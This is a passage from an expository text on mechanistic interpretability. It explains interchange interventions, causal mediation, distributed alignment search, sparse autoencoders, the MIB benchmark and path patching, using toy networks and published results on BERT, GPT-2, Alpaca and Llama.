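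The number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* compares four shapes, each one of three kinds, so it has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues count 81² = 6,561 tests for a single gate, which use one source, and 81³ = 531,441 tests with two sources. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm agree on every test. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so its score depends on which pairs the researchers choose to run.

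### What the copied values mean

In a trained network, a researcher usually can't tell which values of a few hundred neurons mean "equal" and which mean "unequal". An interchange intervention doesn't require this knowledge. The state (1, 0) of our first two hidden neurons means "unequal" because it occurs when x₁ and x₂ differ. So to fix B₁ at "unequal", we run the network on an input where they differ and copy the resulting state of those neurons.

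This is also why the test uses only values that the neurons reach on some input. A state that no input produces, such as (1, 1), has no assigned meaning. The state of the whole network after a swap can still be new, because it combines neurons from two runs. In our example it isn't new. The hidden layer ends up at 1, 0, 0, 1, which is also its state on the input 1, 0, 0, 1. In a trained network, a swap may produce a state that no input does, which is one way the test can go wrong.

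As with the rival circuit in the previous section, this fails if one state would have to represent two different values. For example, we can't map B₁ to the first hidden neuron alone, because that neuron is 0 both when x₁ and x₂ are equal and when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

We can see the contradiction easily because the hidden neurons hold only 0 or 1. In a trained network, two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same hidden values, so even a bad mapping usually gives each state a single meaning, and only the swaps can show that the mapping is wrong.

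### Why the choice of pairs matters

The bad mapping fails many of the swaps but passes a surprising number. If we copy only the first hidden neuron and compare the output with the circuit's prediction for B₁, the network passes 176 of the 256 tests, an IIA of 69%. A neuron with no connection to the output would pass 128 tests, or 50%, even though copying its value can't change the output.

The table separates tests where the circuit's output should change from tests where it shouldn't. The output should change exactly when B₁ differs between the base and source inputs.

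| What we copy | Passes when the output should change | Passes when it should not | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | 128 of 128 | 128 of 128 | 100% |
| First neuron only | 64 of 128 | 112 of 128 | 69% |
| A neuron with no effect | 0 of 128 | 128 of 128 | 50% |

The useless neuron passes every test in which the high-level model predicts no change. If nine in ten of our pairs were tests like this, the neuron would have an IIA of 90%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often the high-level model predicted a change and what a component with no effect would have scored on the same pairs.

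Pairs for which the small model predicts no change are also useful tests. If copying one "unequal" state over another changes the output, the neurons must also carry something that the small model leaves out. The first-neuron mapping fails 16 of these tests. In each one, x₁ is larger in the base input and x₂ is larger in the source input, so copying the first neuron sets it to 0 while the second neuron is still 0, and the network outputs "equal".

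### The first experiments on language models

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, applied an early version of this test to BERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. Without "not", only the reverse inference is valid. Their dataset had 2,678 pairs of sentences that differed in a single noun, and 1,202 of them contained "not".

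A BERT model trained on a general dataset got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right, but only 2.2% of those with it, apparently because it ignored the negation. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it was right on 90.0% of negated pairs whose changed nouns had not appeared in that training. The researchers thought it might have learned a simple algorithm that finds the relation between the two nouns and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". But they considered the accuracy weak evidence for this, since nothing formally ties success on such a task to a particular internal structure.

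The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the relation between the nouns. The researchers considered 36 places where BERT might store it, the outputs of 12 layers for each of three tokens: the two nouns and a special token at the start of the text. Swapping every pair of examples at every place would have taken about 258 million runs. Instead, they tried a random selection of swaps and picked the most promising place, the third layer's output for the noun in the second sentence. They then ran all roughly seven million swaps there.

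They looked for sets of examples within which every swap had the effect that the algorithm predicted, and found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In the largest set, the prediction held for all of the about 9,500 swaps between different examples. Each set included many swaps that changed BERT's answer, so the sets were not made up of easy pairs. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. They did not report an overall success rate.

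This is good evidence that BERT follows the algorithm on some sentences, but the largest set is less than 4% of the dataset and includes only 13 of the 69 distinct specific nouns (such as "flowers" for "plants"). The comparison with random effects is also a weak test, because the parts of a trained network don't behave randomly even when they don't do what we proposed. Geiger and colleagues claim only that BERT partly implements the algorithm. They note that their search could have missed larger sets, and that BERT might store the relation in different places for different sentences.

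*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared a BERT-based network with a recurrent one on sentences with quantifiers as well as negation. Geiger and colleagues tested simplified versions of the tree-shaped procedure behind the task, keeping only some of its intermediate variables. They again looked for the largest set of examples on which all swaps worked, and required at least one swap in the set to make a difference. They also tested versions of the procedure with one node altered. These did not produce larger sets, which suggests that the result depended on the particular procedure and not just on its general shape.

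Only the BERT-based network showed any sign of following the procedure, so a network can fail the test. But the comparison is limited because the recurrent network had not learned the task well. A network that solved it some other way would have been a better comparison.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* comes closer to this. It reports that a BERT model trained on the same type of task, with extra generated examples, had excellent accuracy but very low IIA. The researchers had chosen in advance which part of BERT to map to a variable for the sentence's object, so the low score rules out only that mapping. BERT could still have followed the procedure using other neurons. Even so, the result shows that IIA measures something accuracy does not.

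### Present in the network, or used by it?

Before swapping anything, Geiger, Richardson and Potts used probes to look for the relation between the nouns. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. To make sure a probe was not just memorising examples, they trained another on random labels and checked that it did much worse.

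The probes found the relation at 34 of the 36 places, all except the first two layers' outputs for the special token. The researchers also trained probes to predict the final answer, and the combined results suggested that the special token's third and fourth layers might store the relation before BERT used it. But the most promising place for swaps was at one of the nouns. Because the probes detected the relation almost everywhere, they could not show where BERT was using it.

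The thirteen-variable network contains information that has no effect on its output. When x₁ and x₂ differ, its first two hidden neurons are (1, 0) if x₁ is larger and (0, 1) if x₂ is larger. A probe could learn to identify the larger input from these neurons with perfect accuracy. But the next layer uses only their sum, which is 1 in both cases. An interchange intervention that copies one state over the other therefore never changes the output, which shows that the network doesn't use this information.

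The 2021 study found the same problem in practice, with probes detecting information at places where it had no effect on the output. Mueller and colleagues add that a probe can succeed by detecting a different property that correlates with the intended one. Probes are still a quick way to decide where to try swaps, and the Stanford AI Lab post recommends them for this because a large network has too many possible mappings to test them all.

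### Causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, arrived at almost the same experiment through mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and its output.

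They studied gender bias. In their example, the model is given "The nurse said that" and assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Let y be the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raises y to about 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional increase in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

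To find how much of this effect passes through a component Z, they measured two further quantities. In the notation we used for IIA, and with each sentence shortened to its noun, they are:

indirect effect = y(nurse; Z ← man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man; Z ← nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

To measure the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept the sentence about the nurse but gave Z the value it has for "man". This is an interchange intervention with the nurse sentence as base and the man sentence as source. To measure the direct effect, they swapped the base and source, so the word changed but Z kept its old value. They averaged both effects over many sentences.

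The Stanford AI Lab post describes mediation analysis as causal abstraction in which the small model is a three-variable chain, input → Z → output. The input can affect the output only through Z, so copying Z from the source run should produce the source run's output, whatever the base input was. If the chain is correct, the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero. Usually a component carries only part of the effect, so researchers report how large that part is instead of simply accepting or rejecting the chain.

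A chain is easy to test because it doesn't require a theory of what Z represents, but this also limits what it can explain. In the worked example on the thirteen-variable network, both inputs gave false. A chain with the first two hidden neurons as Z therefore predicts that the output will still be false after the swap, but the output becomes true. The swap shows that these neurons matter, but predicting its result requires the fuller circuit, in which the output also depends on whether x₃ = x₄.

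Vig and colleagues also applied the method to the smallest version of GPT-2, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared how likely the model was to continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They then changed "she" to "he" and copied attention weights between the two runs. Copying the weights of 10 heads had as large an effect as copying those of all 144. The first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. They found no similar concentration in a GPT-2 with random weights.

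The ten heads match the combined effect of all the heads, which is only the part of the total effect that passes through attention weights. Vig and colleagues also found that the heads' separate effects added up to nearly their combined effect, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% across the models and datasets they compared. This made it reasonable to study the heads one at a time. That approach doesn't always work, because later layers can compensate for a change to an earlier one, as McGrath and colleagues found.

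## What if a concept is spread over many neurons?

The interchange interventions described so far copy whole neurons, so they work only if each high-level variable has its own neurons, as in the thirteen-variable network. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may depend on a pattern across hundreds of neurons. Copying a single neuron then moves parts of several concepts at once. Researchers usually address this by describing the layer in new coordinates, chosen so that each concept has its own, and copying those instead of neurons.

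### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If we copied its value from a run on a picture of a cat into a run on a picture of an empty street, later layers might respond as if a car had appeared.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes each concept as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for every neuron in the layer. A weighted sum of the neurons' activations then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of the direction to the activations makes it stronger. If the direction lies along an axis, a single neuron represents the concept. The idea that concepts are patterns over many units goes back at least to 1986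 and the work of Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others.

A layer of n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to each other. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more than n concepts by letting the directions overlap, which causes some interference between concepts. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two neurons, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so only the first concept is passed on to the next layer. If the first two concepts are present together, each measures only 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best when few concepts occur at the same time.

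Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition if the directions are tilted relative to the axes.

### The 20-degree rotation

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give an example with two bits and two hidden neurons. The network returns 1 if both input bits, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its hidden neurons are

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

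where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The output neuron undoes this rotation, adds the two bits and checks whether the sum is 2.

| Input | Hidden neurons | After rotating back | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The natural small model has one variable for each bit and an output that combines them. Suppose we map the first bit to y₁, and take 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 0 as the source. The small model predicts an output of 1, because the first bit becomes 1 and the second is already 1. Copying y₁ from the source gives hidden values of 0.94 and 0.94. The output neuron undoes the rotation and gets about 0.56 and 1.20. These add up to about 1.77, so it returns 0 and the test fails.

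If we rotate back before swapping, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which corresponds to hidden values of 1.28 and 0.60, and the network returns 1, as predicted. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, copying the first rotated coordinate passes every test, while copying y₁ passes 13, only one more than copying a neuron with no effect would pass.

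The rotation is an invertible change of variables for the layer's activations, so it loses no information and doesn't change the network's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues prove that a network re-described in this way is always an exact transformation of the original. We can therefore look for a constructive abstraction of the re-described network, using groups of rotated coordinates instead of groups of neurons.

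### When a feature can serve as a variable

Setting one rotated coordinate changes both neurons, by amounts that depend on their current values. Geiger and colleagues define an intervention algebra to decide when such an edit still counts as an intervention on a variable. The algebra is a set of edits that combine the way ordinary interventions do. Edits to different features must commute, meaning their order makes no difference, and a second edit to the same feature must completely override the first.

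They illustrate this with the digits of whole numbers. If we start with 472, setting the tens digit to 1 and the units digit to 9 gives 419 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 1 and then to 5 gives 452, as if we had never made the first edit. Each digit can therefore be a variable, even though a single number contains all of them. Flipping a bit doesn't qualify as this kind of edit, because a second flip restores the original value instead of giving the same result as one flip.

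The rotated coordinates meet both conditions, but the three overlapping directions from the superposition example do not. Suppose we start at (0, 0) and move along the first direction until the first concept measures 1, then move along the second direction until the second concept measures 1. The second edit reduces the first concept's measurement to 0.25. In the opposite order, the second concept ends up at 0.25. No rotation can fix this, because two neurons have only two coordinates for the three concepts. If a network uses superposition heavily, its concepts cannot all be independent variables in the same linear description of a layer.

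### Learning the rotation

We could undo the 20-degree rotation because we knew the angle. In a trained network nobody knows it, and for a layer of 4,096 numbers the rotation is a matrix with about 16.8 million entries. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the matrix by gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that also trains neural networks. Earlier studies had tried hand-picked groups of neurons one after another. DAS works as follows:

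1. Choose a high-level variable V, a layer of the network and the number k of rotated coordinates that will hold V. In a language model, also choose a token position. Start with a random rotation matrix R.
2. Run the network on a base input b and a source input s, and record the layer's activations, h_b and h_s. Multiply both by R to get the rotated coordinates.
3. Replace the k chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
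4. Rotate the result back with R⁻¹, put it into the base run and let the later layers respond.
5. Run the small model on b with V fixed at its value on s. Compute a loss that is large when the network gives a low probability to the small model's output.
6. Adjust R to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs. The network's weights and the small model stay fixed throughout.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to replacing h_b with

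h = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s),

where P₁ keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. To look for several variables at once, we give each its own block of coordinates and its own source input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats the coordinates left over as a subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. This makes sense only if the small model covers everything that matters in the layer. If DAS looks for one variable at a time, the remaining coordinates may well contain others.

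The small model's predictions guide the search, so DAS can find only variables that somebody has already proposed. It also trains the rotation on the same kind of test that later measures its success, so it is especially important to check the result on new pairs of inputs.

### The first results

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The thirteen-variable network solves the same task for bits. Here each object was a random vector. The trained network had three ReLU layers and solved the task perfectly on vectors that were not in its training data. They then compared three small models that would also solve the task: one with a variable for each of the two comparisons, one with a variable for the first comparison only, and one whose variable stores the identity of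 the first object.

| Small model | DAS | Closest grouping of whole neurons | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The figures are the best IIA scores in the first hidden layer. This layer clearly represents both comparisons, but a neuron-by-neuron analysis would have missed them. The layer has 16 neurons, and using one coordinate per comparison gave an IIA of 0.88, while using eight gave 1.00. In the second layer the best IIA was only 0.67, presumably because the network had begun to combine the two comparisons.

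These numbers are slightly less reliable because they come from the pairs used for training and are the best of three runs. The paper also prints the same nine scores for the search over groups of neurons in this experiment and in a separate one on BERT, so at least one set is probably a mistake. The comparison with the closest grouping of neurons does not depend on those scores.

That separate experiment reused the single-noun inference task, where Geiger, Richardson and Potts had matched BERT to a simple algorithm only for small sets of examples. DAS produced a perfect match across the training pairs. In layer 9, the special token at the start of the text had 256 rotated coordinates that behaved like a variable for the relation between the two nouns, and another 256 that behaved like one for negation.

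Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation within the coordinates for the nouns' relation. These coordinates split almost perfectly into smaller groups for the identities of the two nouns, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Apparently, BERT had stored both words side by side, and later layers compared them. The same check on the object-comparing network gave 0.51, about chance, so that network had stored the result of the comparison. Both networks had scored 100% on the original test. A perfect IIA can therefore mean either that the coordinates hold the variable or that they hold the values from which a later layer computes it.

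### How Alpaca compares prices

With DAS, the researcher has to choose k. A layer of 1,024 numbers allows 1,024 choices, and trying only a few could miss the right one. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns how many coordinates to use for a variable. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to take from the source. The weights are close to 1 inside a block and close to 0 outside it, and training moves the edges of the block. The edges sharpen as training continues, and in the final test every weight is exactly 0 or 1.

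They applied the method to Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters that follows written instructions. Most earlier work on causal abstraction had used small models trained for one task. Alpaca had to answer "yes" if a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four small models, each of which would always be right:

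- **Lower limit.** One variable records whether the price is above the lower limit. The output combines this with a check of the upper limit.
- **Both limits.** Two variables record whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.
- **Midpoint.** The variable is the midpoint between the limits. The output checks whether the price is within half the bracket's width of it.
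- **Bracket.** One variable stores both limits as an interval, and the output checks whether the price falls inside.

| Small model | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two models fit Alpaca much better than the others, especially compared with a random rotation. The lower-limit model scores slightly higher than the one with both limits, but this doesn't make it the better explanation, because it makes predictions about fewer interventions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that finding two variables at once is harder. The lower-limit model also scores above Alpaca's own accuracy of 85%, which can happen when a swap replaces a faulty internal value with a correct one.

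The results also held when the task changed. A rotation trained on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 when the limits were 2.51 and 5.51. The two-limit model scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead. On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the score was 0.71. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that Alpaca used the same mechanism on those inputs and narrowly missed the right answer.

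Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on a model of the same size with random weights. The highest IIA was 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero on the changed versions of the task. A flexible search can find some accidental structure in a large network, but here that structure did not hold when the wording changed. Even so, they claim only that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, perhaps not the only one, and that a failed search does not prove there is nothing to find.

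### Features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without a proposed small model. It is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list of features f, and its decoder adds up one direction per feature to rebuild the activations. In a common version,

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

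Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalising active features, so that most features are zero on any given input. Because the list of features is longer than h, an SAE can give each of several overlapping concepts its own feature. In our superposition example, it could have three features for the two neurons, while a rotation allows only two. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents, and can use the features as nodes in a causal graph.

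This flexibility makes SAE features less like proper variables. The reconstruction is not exact, so an SAE is only approximately a change of variables. Its directions also overlap, so changing one feature can alter what another measures. Training also doesn't reward features for matching the steps of an algorithm. A benchmark published in 2025 directly tested whether they do.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

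*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares many of the field's methods on the same tasks, language models and pairs of inputs. The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding individual variables. The two tracks share four tasks: completing a sentence with the right person's name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions from the ARC dataset. The variable track adds RAVEL, where a model has to give a city's country, continent or language. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with two billion and Llama-3.1 with eight billion.

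**Finding circuits.** A method ranks the edges of the network's graph by importance. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked edges and gives the others the values they have on a different input. It does this for circuits that keep from 0.1% of the edges up to the whole graph, and measures the faithfulness of each circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for the other input, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every edge replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full network. One score averages the distance between f and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best:

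| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

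Attribution patching estimates the effect of every possible swap from the network's gradients, which is much faster than performing the swaps. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the two inputs, and this version did best overall. Information flow routes, which rely on vector similarity and involve no intervention, did worse, though usually much better than a random ranking.

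Surprisingly, swapping each edge exactly was not always best. On the names task, it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 (lower is better) but 0.49 for Qwen, while the gradient estimate scored 0.02 for Qwen. Exact swapping is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also measures edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The researchers also trained a model with a known circuit for the names task. The best method recovered that circuit's edges with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

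The benchmark's other circuit score averages f itself and is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that favour the wrong answer can make a circuit better than the network it came from. In November 2025, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues reported new entries from three teams in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team averaged four ranking methods and raised this score for GPT-2 on the names task to 2.43, from 1.85 for the best gradient method. Another team discarded edges whose effects changed sign between samples. Its entry matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods on several tasks. But for Llama on multiple-choice questions, it got 0.45 on the score where 0 is best, while plain attribution patching had got 0.09. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner.

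The second track, on finding variables, is closer to our question. For the multiple-choice tasks, the small model first finds the position of the correct answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. For RAVEL, it has a variable for each attribute of a city, so changing the country variable should change the answer to a question about the country but not to one about the language. Half the questions ask about the changed attribute, so a method that changes all the attributes at once does badly.

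DAS learned its own coordinates, while the other methods trained a mask to pick out which ready-made coordinates matched the variable. The ready-made coordinates were neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or features from publicly available SAEs. The table gives the average IIA across layers for Llama, in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, colours | Answer position, ARC Easy | City's continent | City's country | Carried digit |
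|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. The names task in GPT-2 was scored by the squared error in the model's preference, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for the variable recording the subject's position and 2.08 for the one recording the subject's name, while swapping whole attention heads scored 2.45 and 2.82. DAS does better partly because it alone builds its features with help from the small model, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods without that help.

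More surprisingly, SAE features did worse on average in every column than the neurons they were meant to improve on, even though both had a mask trained with the small model's help. An SAE trained differently might do better. The benchmark also tests only variables that somebody already knew to look for, while SAEs are most useful when nobody has a hypothesis. But for finding where a network stores a known variable, these results give little reason to prefer an SAE to the raw neurons.

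### Are concepts really encoded linearly?

DAS assumes that rotating a layer is enough to separate its variables, and the method's successes are evidence for this. Rotation gave a perfect match in the object-comparing network and a close one in Alpaca. On the benchmark's colour questions, the best layer for the answer's position scored between 91% and 100% in all three models.

These results don't show that each concept is a single direction. In Alpaca, each variable occupied 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 coordinates, even though it had only two possible values, yes and no. Boundless DAS might have kept more coordinates than necessary, but the finding fits a subspace with many dimensions better than a single direction. A search limited to rotations would also miss any other kind of code, so it can't show that a network has none.

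The claim that all concepts are linear has at least one clear counterexample. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude instead of in a different direction. This is like storing 3 and 5 as the single number 0.35. Both digits lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them, yet we can change either digit without changing the other. Geiger and colleagues' theory allows such features, because edits to digits form an intervention algebra. The restriction to rotations comes from DAS. Larger networks in the same study developed linear codes, so the smallest ones may have used the compact code because they lacked space.

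The evidence from language models is less clear. One team in the 2025 shared task added non-linear functions to DAS. The simpler of its two versions raised Llama's average IIA on RAVEL from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. The other version, which added a small neural network, did about equally well, and raised the score for the answer's position in the colour questions from 77% to 81%.

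These gains might mean that Llama's knowledge of cities is partly non-linear. But Arad and colleagues note that the additional network was active only during training, so it may just have helped the search find a better set of coordinates. The simpler version also did no better than DAS on the carried digit, which Mueller and colleagues had suggested might have a non-linear code. And a sufficiently flexible map can find variables that the model doesn't contain, so Arad and colleagues ask for further controls before anyone takes the higher scores as evidence of what the model uses.

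## Is a circuit also a causal abstraction?

Distributed alignment search needs a small model that somebody has already proposed. Much of mechanistic interpretability starts instead from the network's own graph. Researchers delete the nodes and edges that a particular behaviour doesn't need and call the remaining subgraph a circuit. A circuit that preserves the behaviour does count as a causal abstraction, but only with a very simple high-level model that leaves out everything that happens inside the circuit.

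### Deleting neurons and grouping them

When we dropped the second hidden layer of the thirteen-variable network, we rewrote the output's rule to keep the influence of the dropped neurons. To delete a neuron when finding a circuit, we instead leave the later rules unchanged and give them a substitute for the neuron's value. This is called an ablation.

The second hidden layer holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, where a is 1 if the first pair of inputs differs and b is 1 if the second pair does. The output is true when y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b) is 0. Suppose we want to delete the two neurons that hold a and b. There are three common substitutes:

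- **Zero.** Now y = |a − b|. The output is right on all 16 inputs, although y is 1 instead of 0.01 when the output is false.
- **The mean.** Both neurons average 0.5 over the 16 inputs, so y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99). This gives exactly the original values of y.
- **The value from another input.** If both pairs differ in the other input, the network subtracts 1.98 and always returns true. Over all combinations of inputs, it is wrong one time in eight.

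A circuit of 11 variables and 18 arrows does the whole task with either of the first two substitutes, but makes mistakes with the third. Whether a neuron belongs to the circuit therefore depends partly on how we remove it.

Grouping gave us a graph of seven variables and six arrows, in which one variable meant "the first pair is equal". The circuit is larger, and its variables are still neurons, so the reader has to work out that the first two hidden neurons compare x₁ with x₂.

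### What an ablation tests

Geiger and colleagues describe ablation in terms of causal abstraction, using a high-level model with three variables. X is the input, Y is the output, and Z indicates whether the experimenter has made the deletions. Both X and Z have arrows to Y. If Z is 0, Y is the full network's output. If Z is 1, Y is the behaviour that the circuit should preserve. This model is an exact transformation of the network if and only if the circuit preserves the behaviour.

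This three-variable model omits the circuit's internal steps. When Z is 1, Y's rule could be a table of correct answers, so every circuit that gives those answers matches the model, whatever steps it takes. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can test whether a network uses a concept, but not how the network uses it.

A circuit still shows something that the three-variable model omits: which components could be performing the computation and which paths between them can carry information. To turn this into an explanation, a researcher has to find out what the components represent. In their 2024 survey, Mueller and colleagues complain that studies often leave the basic causal units of a mechanism undefined.

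### Path patching

An ordinary interchange intervention on an attention head affects everything that comes after it, so it can't show which later component the head acts through. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. To test the connection from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations.
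2. Run the base input again with the sender at its source value and every other attention head held at its base value. Record the value that the receiver takes.
3. Run the base input a third time with the receiver fixed at this value. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the change in the output.

Geiger and colleagues describe this as a nested interchange intervention, because the value copied in the last step comes from a run that already included a swap.

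We can try it on the thirteen-variable network. On the base input 0, 0, 0, 0 the output is true, and on the source input 1, 0, 0, 0 the first hidden neuron is 1 instead of 0. Copying this 1 into the base run makes y equal to 0.01, so the output becomes false. If we let only the neuron that holds a respond to the change, y stays at 0 and the output stays true. If we let only the neuron that holds ReLU(a − b) respond, y becomes 1 and the output becomes false. The change therefore reaches the output through the neuron that compares a with b.

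### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find what became the field's standard example of a circuit. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy on this task, presumably because its measure doesn't limit the choice to the two names. The circuit explains the model's preference between the two names, which is only part of its prediction.

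Wang and colleagues removed a head's information by replacing its output with the head's average output over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name occurs at a certain place and removed the information that one name occurs twice. An average over the original sentences would have kept both, because each of them repeats a name.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output and found three late heads that had a strong positive effect on it. They called these heads name movers because the heads attended most to the right name and copied whatever they attended to. When the team simulated full attention to a name, that name was among these heads' top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

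The name movers attend to Mary and not to John, and path patching into their queries pointed to four earlier heads as the reason. These heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They depend in turn on heads that detect the repetition. Some of these attend from the second "John" back to the first, while others, called induction heads, attend to the word after the first "John".

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, sorted into seven classes. Each head matters only at certain tokens, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. It kept 87% of the logit difference when the other heads were replaced by their averages. Wang and colleagues summarise its algorithm as finding all the names, discarding the repeated one and returning the remaining one.

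This algorithm is a high-level model with meaningful variables, and deleting heads could not have established it. Some of the best evidence came when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the repetition-detecting heads with those the heads would give if the first "John" were in a different place. The logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the four steering heads directly. When they changed the name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% of the drop from direct patching. These heads therefore seem to pass on where the repeated name first occurred rather than which name it was, and that position is the kind of variable used in causal abstraction.

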